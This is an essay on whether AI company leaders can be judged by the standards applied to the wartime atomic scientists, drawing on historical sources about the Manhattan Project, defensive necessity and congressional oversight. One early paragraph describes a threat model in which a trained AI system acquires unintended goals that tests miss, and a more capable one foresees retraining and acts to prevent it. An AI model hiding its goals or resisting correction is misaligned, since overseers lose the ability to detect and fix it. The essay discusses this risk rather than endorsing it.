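# Judging AI company leaders by the standards applied to the wartime atomic scientists

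## The comparison, and when a difference matters morally

The atomic scientists were the physicists, chemists and engineers who worked on the British and American bomb projects between 1939 and 1945. Their work came together in the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that the United States Army set up in 1942 with British participation. Within three years it had produced two types of working atomic bomb, and in August 1945 American aircrews dropped one of each on Japanese cities. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed them. His name now stands for the whole project, which is a little misleading. In a 2018 lecture that the Atomic Photographers Guild published as *Robert Julius Oppenheimer* (2023), the historian Richard Rhodes complained that the laboratory "eclipses armies of workers and vast factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge".

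The AI leaders are the founders and chief executives of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Elon Musk founded xAI. Their companies sell access to current systems and spend heavily on stronger ones. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, reported that Altman and Musk expected AI to match or outperform people within four years at most work that can be done on a laptop. Pillay also reported that Altman in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that Musk in 2025 put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20%. Musk's figure is a catastrophe estimate, meaning a person's stated probability that advanced AI will kill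 or permanently disempower most of humanity.

The fear stems from how frontier systems are made. Developers train a very large network on text and other data, then adjust it repeatedly to produce more of the outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Several different goals can lead to the same high scores, so a system may end up with a goal its makers did not intend, and they may not notice because it behaves as they wish in every case they test. They can retrain a weak system, but one more capable than its overseers might foresee the retraining and act to prevent it.

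In a podcast interview covered in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman described that outcome as people permanently losing control of systems far more capable than themselves. He also described a quite different fear, that one person, company or country gains too much power over everyone else. He called both scenarios caricatures, extremes in which everything goes badly wrong.

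### Likeness claimed and denied

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed. People were already applying it to individuals in September 2023, when a *New York* magazine profile called Altman the Oppenheimer of our age. When the magazine reposted the profile in 2026, readers objected that Oppenheimer had at least had moral reservations, as the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα recounts in *Είναι ο Σαμ Αλτμαν ο Οπενχάιμερ της εποχής μας;* (2026).

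Altman drew the comparison as early as 2015, when he wrote to Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 leading researchers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026). In October 2026 a *Vanity Fair* interviewer told him that if this was the Manhattan Project, he was Oppenheimer. Altman neither accepted nor rejected the title. He said he did not want to show "false modesty", but that AI was "a collective effort", the work of a small number of brilliant scientists and engineers. He also called AI a "new fire" that people had been given and, according to Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026), repeated the word "Prometheus" when the interviewer offered it. He accepts the comparison in terms of talent and achievement. That leaves open whether anyone was entitled to run the risk, although he did say "We feel the weight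 of this", in a passage that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* quotes.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) asks why people go on building something they think could end civilization. He looked for the physicists' answers in Rhodes's history of the bomb and found that they sounded "eerily similar" to those AI developers now give. One answer is that the technology is inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, concluded in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb whatever he did, and he took sleeping pills for at least the next 28 years. A second answer is that the enemy will build it. Tallarita adds the bomb's value as a mark of national power and an inability to believe that the worst will happen, which he admits he shares about AI.

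This is a persuasive explanation of conduct, but it cannot serve as a defence of anyone. Tallarita does not offer it as one, and he grants that some things are different this time. Two people can give the same reason and only one of them be right, because "the enemy will build it" is a good reason only if there is an enemy who will. Inevitability is a weaker reason still, because knowing that somebody will eventually build a thing does not settle who should build it, how soon, or with what precautions.

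The columnist Peggy Noonan rejected the comparison in "Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer", which the *Wall Street Journal* published on 8 October 2026 and Mint carried in full. Her main argument was that the United States government began the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science, whereas private companies began, funded and built AI with no comparable public oversight. She added that the physicists worked under the pressure of a world war, while AI companies face no such pressure to race. A week later she made this point more specific, complaining that AI had never had a declared objective like "win the war".

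Her contrast about oversight is sound for the origins of the two enterprises, but two other parts of the column are weaker. She writes that all of AI's leaders admit it may bring physical disaster, yet Pillay quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft saying in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. She also names the wish to avoid invading Japan as the wartime pressure, but that came at the end of the project, which the scientists had started with Germany in mind.

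Adam Tooze, an economic historian, made a related case in a *Financial Times* column that appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*. He wrote that the main actors today are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those in the bomb project were scientists, soldiers and officials. He added that the kind of existential danger now discussed in Silicon Valley became part of the nuclear story only in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb. That corrects Tallarita's description of the physicists as building something they knew could wipe out humanity, although some did look that far ahead. The weapon they were making in 1943 could destroy a city, while several AI leaders describe what they are making as a possible threat to the species. If these leaders believe their own estimates, they need a stronger reason for going ahead than the physicists did.

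The most systematic list of differences dates from 2019. In Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a historian and a philosopher of science argue as follows:

- The hard science came first. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
- The bomb posed a well-defined problem, and after the test explosion of July 1945 everyone involved knew they had solved it. Researchers do not even agree on how they would recognise a general artificial intelligence.
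- Scientists fleeing Europe in the 1930s had gathered in the United States, and the war put nearly all the relevant experts to work on one military goal. AI researchers are spread across competing, profit-driven firms.
- The project cost $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 money, a sum that only a wealthy state at war would concentrate on one technical aim.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the work.

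The spending comparison they made in 2019 has since reversed. They wrote then that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's cost, and thought investment on that scale might accumulate worldwide over several decades. Forbes India's *Sam Altman*, a profile from early 2026, gave an estimate of $500 billion for large technology companies' spending on AI data centres and chips in that year alone, more than sixteen times the Manhattan Project's adjusted cost. Several companies share that total, so it is not one coordinated project, but the same profile reported that OpenAI alone was seeking $100 billion in new investment. Inflation since 2019 accounts for very little of the difference.

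Martin and Halina accept one similarity. A technology succeeds only if people also manage it well, and the atomic scientists failed at that. A group of them in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes the same point when he tells Pillay that some AI chief executives face an "Oppenheimer moment", in which the builders see control of their creation pass to others.

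### From policy lessons to verdicts

Most scholars who study nuclear technology and AI together are looking for lessons about governance rather than judging individuals. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them by the problem they address: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Scholars typically ask whether an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency could work for software, or what can be learned from the failure in 1946 of the American plan for international control of atomic energy. This focus is partly a result of Hatz's selection rule, which excluded works that made no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks, and so would have excluded a purely moral essay on Oppenheimer and Altman.

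Hatz also defends the analogy against critics who say the technologies differ too much, and her defence shows why moral judgement needs a separate method. If a nuclear inspection scheme would fail for AI because software is easy to copy and hide, policy researchers learn something useful from that difference. But if the atomic scientists were right because of some fact that is missing from the AI case, their example does not justify what the AI leaders do.

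### Testing a difference

Any two cases differ in countless ways, including trivial ones such as how the people involved dressed. A difference, or disanalogy, matters morally only if the verdict on one case depends on it. We can test this by taking a verdict on the physicists and the reason given for it, identifying the fact the reason rests on, and asking whether the verdict would still hold if that fact were absent and everything else stayed the same.

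The test does not require agreement about the physicists. The New Atlantis describes how their work on the bomb won them the gratitude of free peoples in 1945 and later led others to revile them as evil geniuses. Both judgements rest on facts, and one can test either.

The claim "he was right to join because Germany might get the bomb first" rests on what the Allies had reason to fear. Germany was not close to a bomb, and Martin and Halina call its project "a dud", but nobody on the Allied side knew this, and they had good grounds for fearing the opposite. Suppose a physicist in 1942 had the same skills, the same offer from the Army and the same weapon in prospect, but no hostile state was able to build one. He would be helping to make a device for killing the people of whole cities, and his remaining reasons (the fascination of the problem, his career, his country's standing) look far too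 weak to justify that. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the physicists at Birmingham whose 1940 memorandum Tallarita quotes, had already seen this. They thought the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, and they based the case for having one on the possibility that Germany would have one too.

So the sentence fails without the threat, but the imaginary physicist might still be right to join. The method eliminates only one argument at a time, and there may be others. Somebody could argue, for example, that joining would help shorten the war with Japan, and that reason would need its own test.

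An AI leader who says "if we do not build it, someone worse will" is making the same kind of argument. For it to be as strong, he must say who that someone is, give evidence about them, and explain why building first reduces the danger. That last explanation is harder to give than it was in 1942. A German bomb was dangerous because of who would hold it, and an Allied bomb might deter its use. An AI system that pursues goals nobody intended is dangerous whoever builds it, and owning another such system does not deter it. The argument therefore fits Altman's fear of concentrated power much better than his fear of lost control, unless the company that gets there first is also the more careful one, as AI leaders commonly believe of their own companies.

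### Justification, excuse and blame

Defenders of the atomic scientists often confuse justifications with excuses. A justification shows that an act was right, or at least permitted, while an excuse lessens the blame for an act that was still wrong. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has a justification. If he runs it because a passenger is holding a gun to his head, and he hits a cyclist, he has an excuse. He wronged the cyclist, but we blame him little or not at all. How much we blame a person depends on what he knew, how much pressure he was under and what else he could have done.

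The German threat, if it counted in the physicists' favor at all, was a justification, while ignorance of the project's purpose, which was common among its factory workers, was an excuse. The physicists' mistaken belief in the threat is harder to classify. Some philosophers hold that only a real threat can justify an act, so the physicists were merely excused, because Germany was not about to have a bomb. Others judge an act by the evidence the person had or could reasonably have obtained, and on that view the physicists were justified as long as the evidence supported their belief. The second view is more useful for comparing the two groups, because AI leaders also act on forecasts that may prove false and that nobody can yet check against the outcome. It also requires anyone who relies on evidence of a threat to keep checking that evidence.

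A standard is a condition that conduct must meet to be acceptable, and it can become stricter or looser when a fact about the original case no longer holds. Having control over the decision makes it stricter. The Franck Report could only advise, whereas Gibbons describes the heads of the frontier companies as single individuals making consequential decisions about which models to release. A chief executive who approves a release cannot plead in good faith, as a Los Alamos physicist could, that others decided how to use the technology.

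The difference in purpose, however, favors the AI leaders. The physicists set out to build a weapon whose function was mass death. The AI companies are building a general-purpose technology with large civilian uses, and most of the harm Gibbons foresees would come later, when other people misuse it. An ordinary AI product therefore needs much less justification than an atomic bomb did. This difference matters less as the estimated risk of catastrophe rises, because a lack of intent does not make a one-in-five chance of annihilation acceptable.

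Some differences, such as the scale of investment, don't change the moral standard. Martin and Halina had reason to list investment, since they were asking whether a crash programme could succeed. But the project's $2 billion cost is no sensible basis for judging Oppenheimer, and nobody's conduct became better or worse because AI spending passed that sum. Noonan's remark that Altman is a businessman and not a scientist describes a difference that matters almost as little. Holding a chair in physics never entitled anyone to endanger the public, so scientific training matters here only so far as it affects whether a leader can judge the risk or recognise when to defer to someone who can.

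Taking away one fact at a time has a weakness because facts can support a verdict jointly. If a private American company, sincerely afraid of Germany, had started building an atomic bomb in 1942 without any word from the government, it would have had the same defensive reason as the physicists, but most people would still want to know who had given it permission. The usual defence of the physicists relies on both the threat, which gave them a reason to build the bomb, and the state's decision, which gave them the authority.

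## Joining a war against a known enemy, 1939–1942

Refugees made the first case for an atomic bomb, when neither the British nor the American government had asked for one. In the summer of 1939, three Hungarian physicists in the United States, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein, who had himself left Germany, to warn President Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, dated 2 August, a month before the war, Einstein and Szilard (1939) wrote that physicists would almost certainly soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom sets off others. They called a bomb "conceivable—though much less certain". They thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft, so they imagined a boat carrying it into a port.

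The last few lines of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt cover what he and his colleagues knew about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American experiments at an institute where the son of a senior German official worked. This was weak evidence of a bomb project, because it fit a project to generate power about as well. Einstein's requests were also modest. He asked for an unofficial go-between for the government and the physicists, attention to the supply of ore, and money to speed up university experiments, some of it from private donors, but he did not ask the president to build a bomb.

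The outbreak of war delayed the letter, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. The following March, Einstein reported in a second letter, reproduced in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), that German uranium research had become highly secret and that the government had taken over the Institute of Physics and sent its director on leave.

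### The Birmingham memorandum

Frisch and Peierls, who were also refugees, wrote their memorandum for the British government that same month. It goes much further than Einstein's letter and sets out its reasoning. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) states that one bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and that the wind would carry deadly radioactivity for miles beyond it. Frisch and Peierls therefore doubted that the weapon was suitable for Britain. They considered using it as a depth charge near a naval base, but concluded that even this would probably kill many civilians through flooding and radiation.

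They had "no information" that anyone else had thought of the same idea, but all the theory had been published, so they thought Germany might well be working on it. They also said that perhaps nobody in Germany had had the idea yet, and they asked the government to keep their report secret in case a rumour set a German scientist thinking. To find out more, they suggested that agents look for activity at the Czech mines and German purchases of uranium abroad. Agents could also try to locate Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented what they thought was the best method of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

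If Germany got the bomb, no shelter would protect people on a large scale. The most effective reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating enough uranium would take several months at best, so a government that waited until it knew of a German bomb would start too late. Britain should start production at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack.

This reasoning relied on a badly wrong estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a sphere of pure uranium-235, the rare, lighter form of the metal, would explode if its radius exceeded 2.1 centimetres, which corresponds to about 600 grams. They had assumed that neutrons split these atoms about three times as readily as they do. That made the radius three times too small and the mass, which grows with the cube of the radius, about thirty times too small, according to a note added in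 1994. The error made a bomb look easier to build for every country, including Germany, so the danger seemed closer than it was. The case for starting early still held, because waiting for certainty is an even worse plan if production takes longer than expected.

A threat to bomb a German city would work only if Germany believed it, and it would be a bluff unless Britain was willing to carry it out. But carrying it out would mean killing civilians, which was what had made the weapon seem unsuitable. Frisch and Peierls did not resolve this difficulty. They ruled out neither retaliation nor attack, and said that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value.

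Most of the people making these arguments had personal experience of the regime they feared. Mosaic's *The Jewish Nucleus of the Second World War's Atomic Drama* (2021) credits Jewish scientists from Central and Eastern Europe with driving the American project, and describes them as trying to stop the Shoah from continuing. That description applies later knowledge to 1939, when the systematic killing had not begun, but the scientists had already seen the regime strip people of their posts and drive them out. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, had left Italy because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Experience had taught the refugees what Hitler's government was like but much less about the work in German laboratories, and anyone with reason to hate a government may overrate its progress.

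They also had very little power. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not join the British committee that took up the memorandum because they were refugees, so its chairman had to bring them in as consultants. They could warn a government and propose a course of action, but somebody else decided whether to take it.

### Rotblat's reason for joining

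Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in February 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He tried to put the idea out of his mind because he did not think making weapons of mass destruction was a scientist's job. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he described arguing with himself that summer. He thought working on a bomb went against the ideals of science, but that those ideals would not survive a Nazi victory either. He moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, and that August he went back to Poland and consulted his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled that Wertenstein checked his rough calculations and found no mistake. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said he would not do the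 work himself.

The German conquest of Poland a few weeks later decided the matter for Rotblat, who went to Chadwick and proposed experiments on a bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, the Allies could prevent its use only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it ..." Rotblat (1985) wrote in *Leaving the bomb project*, in a passage quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*.

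Before doing any experiments, Rotblat decided that the work was right only while Germany might get the bomb. He said in a 1989 interview that he would never have worked on it for any other reason. When he concluded late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he resigned.

Rotblat later decided that his reasoning had been bad from the start. He thought Hitler would probably have used his last order from the Berlin bunker to destroy London, regardless of retaliation, and might have found it a heroic way to die. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, also reports that he came to see the argument for deterrence as false. This is a serious objection, and anyone in 1939 could have raised it without secret information by asking whether Hitler could be deterred. But it does not prove that an Allied bomb would have been useless. Deterrence might have worked in 1942, when Hitler still had a country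 to lose, even if it would have failed in the last week of a lost war.

### Rabi and Meitner

Isidor Rabi, an American physicist and a friend of Oppenheimer, opposed the Nazis as firmly as anyone at Los Alamos, but he turned down the post of associate director there. He was already helping to run the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developed radar. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* quotes him as saying of the war, "We could lose it with insufficient radar." He had also disliked bombing since he saw photographs of a Japanese raid on a suburb of Shanghai, because a bomb falls on the just and the unjust. He admitted that he was inconsistent about this. His radar helped bombers find German cities, and he minded that less because the people underneath were Nazis.

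Rabi objected to treating the bomb as the culmination of three centuries of physics. Oppenheimer replied to him in February 1943, in a letter that Oppenheimer (1980), in *Letters and Recollections*, includes. If he saw the project that way, he wrote, he would take a different stand. To him it was "the development in time of war of a military weapon of some consequence", and the Nazis left no option about carrying it out. (The surviving carbon copy lacks the word "not", which the editors think the sentence needs.)

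Powers (1988), in *Rabi*, calls Rabi a contradictory figure who refused to work on the bomb full-time but helped whenever Oppenheimer asked. He consulted at Los Alamos and watched the test explosion. He refused full-time work mostly because he thought physicists could do more against Germany elsewhere, so it would be wrong to call him a conscientious objector. His judgement was good, because Britain and America were using radar against Germany while the bomb was still a long shot, and every physicist who moved to Los Alamos left one fewer to help fight German aircraft and submarines.

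Lise Meitner refused any part in building the bomb. After she fled Germany in 1938, she and her nephew, Frisch, gave the first correct explanation of fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. When she was invited to join the bomb project, while living in Sweden, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates this to 1942. Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which takes the words from Ruth Sime's biography, gives 1943 and says she was invited to join Frisch and British colleagues at Los Alamos. The later date is more likely, because the laboratory did not open until the spring of 1943. Yet in August 1945, according to Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner*, she told Eleanor Roosevelt that she hoped the bomb would help to end the war.

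Meitner understood the physics as well as Frisch did and had as much reason to fear Hitler. If the German threat had made it a duty to build the bomb, she and Wertenstein both failed in that duty, which hardly anybody believes. At most, the threat made joining permissible. "I had to" therefore poorly describes what the physicists did, even on a favourable view of them.

### The conditions of defensive necessity

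The argument that Rotblat, Frisch and Peierls relied on is a claim of defensive necessity: a dangerous act is permissible because it is needed to stop a specific grave threat from someone else. It resembles ordinary self-defence. A man may hit an intruder who is coming at him with a knife, but not a neighbour who might buy a knife one day, and he may not go on hitting the intruder after he has dropped it. For a weapon, the argument needs four conditions:

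1. There is an identified aggressor, whose conduct shows that it would use the weapon to do grave harm.
2. There is evidence that the aggressor can build the weapon and may be doing so.
3. No safer course would stop it, and building the weapon would.
4. The response goes no further than the threat requires, and ends when the threat ends.

The physicists met the first condition easily. By March 1940 Germany had taken over Austria, the Czech lands and most of western and central Poland, and the British memorandum named the chemist who might be running a German uranium plant.

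The early physicists had good evidence that Germany could build a bomb, since German scientists had done much of the work that led to fission and anybody could read the published theory. Their evidence that Germany was building one was poor. Einstein's letter of March 1940 strengthened it by reporting secret research under government control, but such research was still some way from a bomb. How much evidence a person needs depends on what he proposes to do, and the early physicists do well by that standard. The letter of 1939 asked for a contact man and laboratory funds. The memorandum called for rapid production, a far larger demand, but it also proposed first separating a small amount of uranium to settle the critical size, and seeking intelligence that might show the fear was groundless. Truthout argues that the decision to start can be faulted only with hindsight, which seems right for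 the research and the first feasibility tests.

The case is weakest on the third condition. Frisch and Peierls considered shelters and dismissed them. They used secrecy as an easy way to slow Germany down, and Einstein raised the possibility of holding back a paper in which Szilard described how to make a chain reaction. Bombing a German separation plant was unreliable, because the plant could be too small to attract attention. Frisch and Peierls were probably right that nothing safer was sure to work, but neither they nor Rotblat gave a reason at the time for thinking that Hitler would respond to a counter-threat.

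The scientists' intentions met the fourth condition, but it never became part of the programme's policy. The British MAUD committee's report of July 1941 recommended making the bomb and added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, unless complete disarmament followed (the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces the passage). Chadwick sat on that committee, so he at least knew that the official reasons already went beyond Germany. Many others did not know this. Makhijani interviewed veterans of the project and found that they had expected Germany to be the target, and had no idea that officials had discussed Germany as the first target and apparently rejected the idea as early as May 1943. Rotblat could use his private condition to decide when to leave, but it put no limit on what anyone did with the bomb.

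Given the evidence they had, the physicists had a defensive justification for finding out whether a bomb was possible, and a weaker one for building it. The case for building it depended on the hope that a bomb would act as a deterrent and on trusting a government to share their purpose.

### What the war added, and what the enemy added

The case for building the atomic bomb began in peacetime, and the United States acted on it for two years before entering the war. This history only partly fits the explanation people often give, as Noonan did, that the physicists differed from the AI leaders because they were at war.

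Roosevelt answered Einstein's letter by appointing a committee in 1939. In May 1941, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* advised that atomic bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. The MAUD report then gave the Americans specific plans for a bomb that an existing aircraft could carry and helped turn their scattered research into a definite project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. On 6 November 1941, a month before Pearl Harbor, the Academy Committee on Uranium (1941) reported that fission bombs might within a few years become the predominant factor in military action. It is hard to believe that the lack of a declared war made this American work indefensible when the same calculations were acceptable in wartime Liverpool, since the Americans feared the same government for the same reasons.

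The reason for building an atomic bomb was the enemy's character and abilities, and a declaration of war alone was not enough. Britain declared war on Finland in December 1941, and nobody would say that Finland justified one. America entered the war after a Japanese attack, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the urgency that followed as coming from fear of being behind Nazi Germany.

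War did change several things. The speed of Poland's defeat convinced Rotblat that German power was real, although in September 1939 he expected Britain to make peace and leave Germany supreme. He started work on the bomb partly because he thought the declared war might not last. War also ruled out safer options, because Britain could no longer bargain with Berlin over uranium or ask for inspections. And it gave governments a reason to spend on a scale no university could approach.

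The war also wore down the physicists' restraint, which counts against them. It made some dangerous work easier to justify, but it made them worse at noticing when they had gone beyond that justification. In May 1943 Oppenheimer wrote to Fermi about poisoning food with radioactive strontium, and advised against attempting it unless they could kill half a million people. Rotblat, who came across the letter decades later, was sure the same men would have thought the plan barbaric in peacetime. The plan, which came to nothing, had little to do with deterring a German bomb.

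AI companies have no enemy like Germany, and this matters much more than the absence of a declared war. Noonan is right that no war has been declared, but she overestimates how much this matters.

### If the feared party is a rival at peace

A person who builds a dangerous technology to beat a rival company cannot point to anything like the fall of Poland, because the rival has no army and has conquered nobody. That person has to say what in the rival's conduct makes it likely to do grave harm, and it is not enough that the rival is ahead. Usually the charge will be that the rival is reckless rather than aggressive and will release a system it cannot control. Recklessness can justify defensive action, such as taking a drunk man's keys to stop him from driving, but getting on the road ahead of him would not stop him.

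The third condition also becomes much stricter. Frisch and Peierls could not report Germany to a court or regulator. A company operates under a government that can inspect it, fine it or close it, and if the law is too weak, people can press for a better one. Anyone who claims that only building first will stop a rival must show that these options would fail or come too late, and ought to have tried them.

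A foreign state at peace falls somewhere between the two, and this is the case AI leaders invoke when they name China. No regulator has authority over a state, but diplomacy, trade controls and agreed inspections are still available. The American steps of 1939 to 1941 are the nearest precedent. They support research, intelligence work and preparations, in contact with the government, against a state whose record gives good reason for fear. They do not show that suspicion alone justifies production at full speed.

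The builder must name a rival, give evidence against it and explain how building first would help. He must show that laws and agreements have failed or cannot work in time, and say now what would make him stop. He must also ask whether the rival could make the same case against him. Two companies may each sincerely fear the other's carelessness, and if both hurry as a result, both fears become more reasonable. Britain and Germany were not in that position in March 1940, because only Germany had spent the previous two years taking over its neighbours.

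## State command, wartime service and pay, 1942–1945

By the end of 1941 the physicists who had pressed for an atomic bomb no longer decided whether the United States would build one. On President Roosevelt's instructions, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, took the uranium work away from the committee that had handled it. A Top Policy Group now set broad policy. The online history *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. None of them was a nuclear physicist. Arthur Compton, Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence ran much of the research, but in theory each was responsible only for his own part of it, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the government published in 1945.

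The Army Corps of Engineers took over the project on 13 August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command the following month. The British, who could not afford a full programme of their own during the war, reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every site, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The National Academies' *Identifying the Veteran Population* (2025) estimates that 500,000 to 600,000 people worked for the project at some point before August 1947. Most were civilians, and many of them worked for private companies under government contract. By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, including hundreds of millions on untried processes.

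During the war, an elected president ordered the army to build the atomic bomb. If authorization means an instruction from someone entitled to decide for the public, the project was authorized. It is much less clear whether Congress also authorized it.

### What Congress knew

On 25 February 1945, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote to Stimson about the difficulty of funding a secret project (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The money came from two broad headings in the military budget, one for the Corps of Engineers and one called "Expediting Production". Patterson reported that he had recently asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money into the second fund. In a closed session, he told its members that the project was most secret, that the president had directed it and that it was very important to winning the war. When they asked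 about the cost, he said the department had spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee showed no sign of opposing him.

Representative Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, was less obliging. A year earlier he had insisted on visiting the works to check stories of waste, but Patterson had talked him out of it. Engel now said he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on, and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson advised Stimson to show him a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Patterson also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen to tour the main sites, so he was not trying to shut Congress out permanently.

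At his meeting with Engel, Patterson said that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Either the second most senior civilian in the War Department was asking for money without knowing what it would buy, or he was misleading people who had to vote on it. Neither fits well with the claim in Noonan's column, as Mint carried it, that the government "understood the exact nature of the science and technology", although a small number of officials did understand it.

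Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and other leaders about a year before Patterson's note. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, the leaders then helped hide the money in larger spending bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and not to be questioned. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* calls the arrangement "a blank check".

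As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated war spending, and the committee decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to let the matter drop. Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb even after Truman became vice president. Truman learned the details from Stimson only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Also in April, Groves (1945) estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and should help to win the war more quickly.

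The subcommittee that heard Patterson knew that it was voting in ignorance, so it gave a kind of permission, although it did not judge the project itself. Ordinary members of the House, who heard only that an item was for the war, gave much less than that. They had approved a war and its budget, but it is a stretch to say that they had approved an atomic bomb.

Secrecy was justified because a leak might have helped Germany, and officials opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks from the project (Aftergood, 2014). The risk of leaks was a strong reason not to describe the physics to several hundred legislators, but a weaker reason not to tell a handful of them, under oath of secrecy, what the weapon was and whom it might kill. Aftergood also describes the project as the template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress, so these practices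 continued after the German threat that had excused them was over.

The scientists did not design these arrangements, and it would be unfair to blame them for what Patterson told Engel. But their authority came from the president and the Army, and most members of the legislature that funded the work did not know what the money was for. This weakens the defence that the public decided through its representatives. The scientists still had more authority than an AI company has if no government instructed it to start.

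### Who had to serve

Martin and Halina describe the experts as "conscripted into the effort to build the bomb". Many young technicians at Los Alamos were literally conscripted, but the scientists whose names are now famous were not.

The Army created its Special Engineer Detachment in May 1943 because the project was short of technical staff and the draft was taking the young men it needed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recruiters looked for soldiers with technical training, most of whom were draftees. Nearly 475 members had reached Los Alamos by the end of 1943, and the unit there grew to 1,823 men by 1945. Seidel reports in *Scientists in uniform* that 42 percent of the laboratory's staff wore uniform. About 29 percent of the detachment had college degrees. Spivey (2025) writes in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* that many members worked directly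 with the scientists, and others were machinists, mechanics or electronics technicians.

Soldiers were much rarer in the project as a whole, and most of the people who built the bomb were civilians. The National Academies count about 5,600 soldiers at the peak in 1945 and call this about 1 percent of the workforce. That percentage appears to compare the soldiers serving at one moment with everyone who ever worked on the project. Patterson gave the number of employees in February 1945 as 120,000, which would put the soldiers' share nearer 5 percent.

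A drafted man at Los Alamos had a far better excuse than a professor. He had not chosen the assignment, could not resign, and sometimes did not know what the work was for. Richard Feynman, a young physicist who ran a group of soldiers operating punched-card calculators, recalled that they spent their days on numbers nobody had explained to them. He persuaded Oppenheimer to get permission for a lecture on the purpose of the work. Seidel quotes Feynman as saying that this produced a "complete transformation", with the men working at night and inventing better methods. After the lecture they could no longer plead ignorance, though they were still under orders. Their enthusiasm also shows that we cannot tell from a man's being drafted whether he would have chosen the work.

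Besides the drafted soldiers and the professors, the project employed civilians young enough to be drafted. They could in principle refuse the work or leave it, but their exemption from military service depended on the job. Project officials processed more than 60,000 draft deferment requests for men at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Chicago, Berkeley and other sites. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring employees under 22, and some young scientists went into the Army and returned to the same laboratory in uniform. A man of 25 who doubted the project had to weigh his doubts against the chance of being sent to the infantry. This pressure lessens any blame for staying, but nearly every healthy American man of his age was under it in 1944, and most did not have the option of laboratory work.

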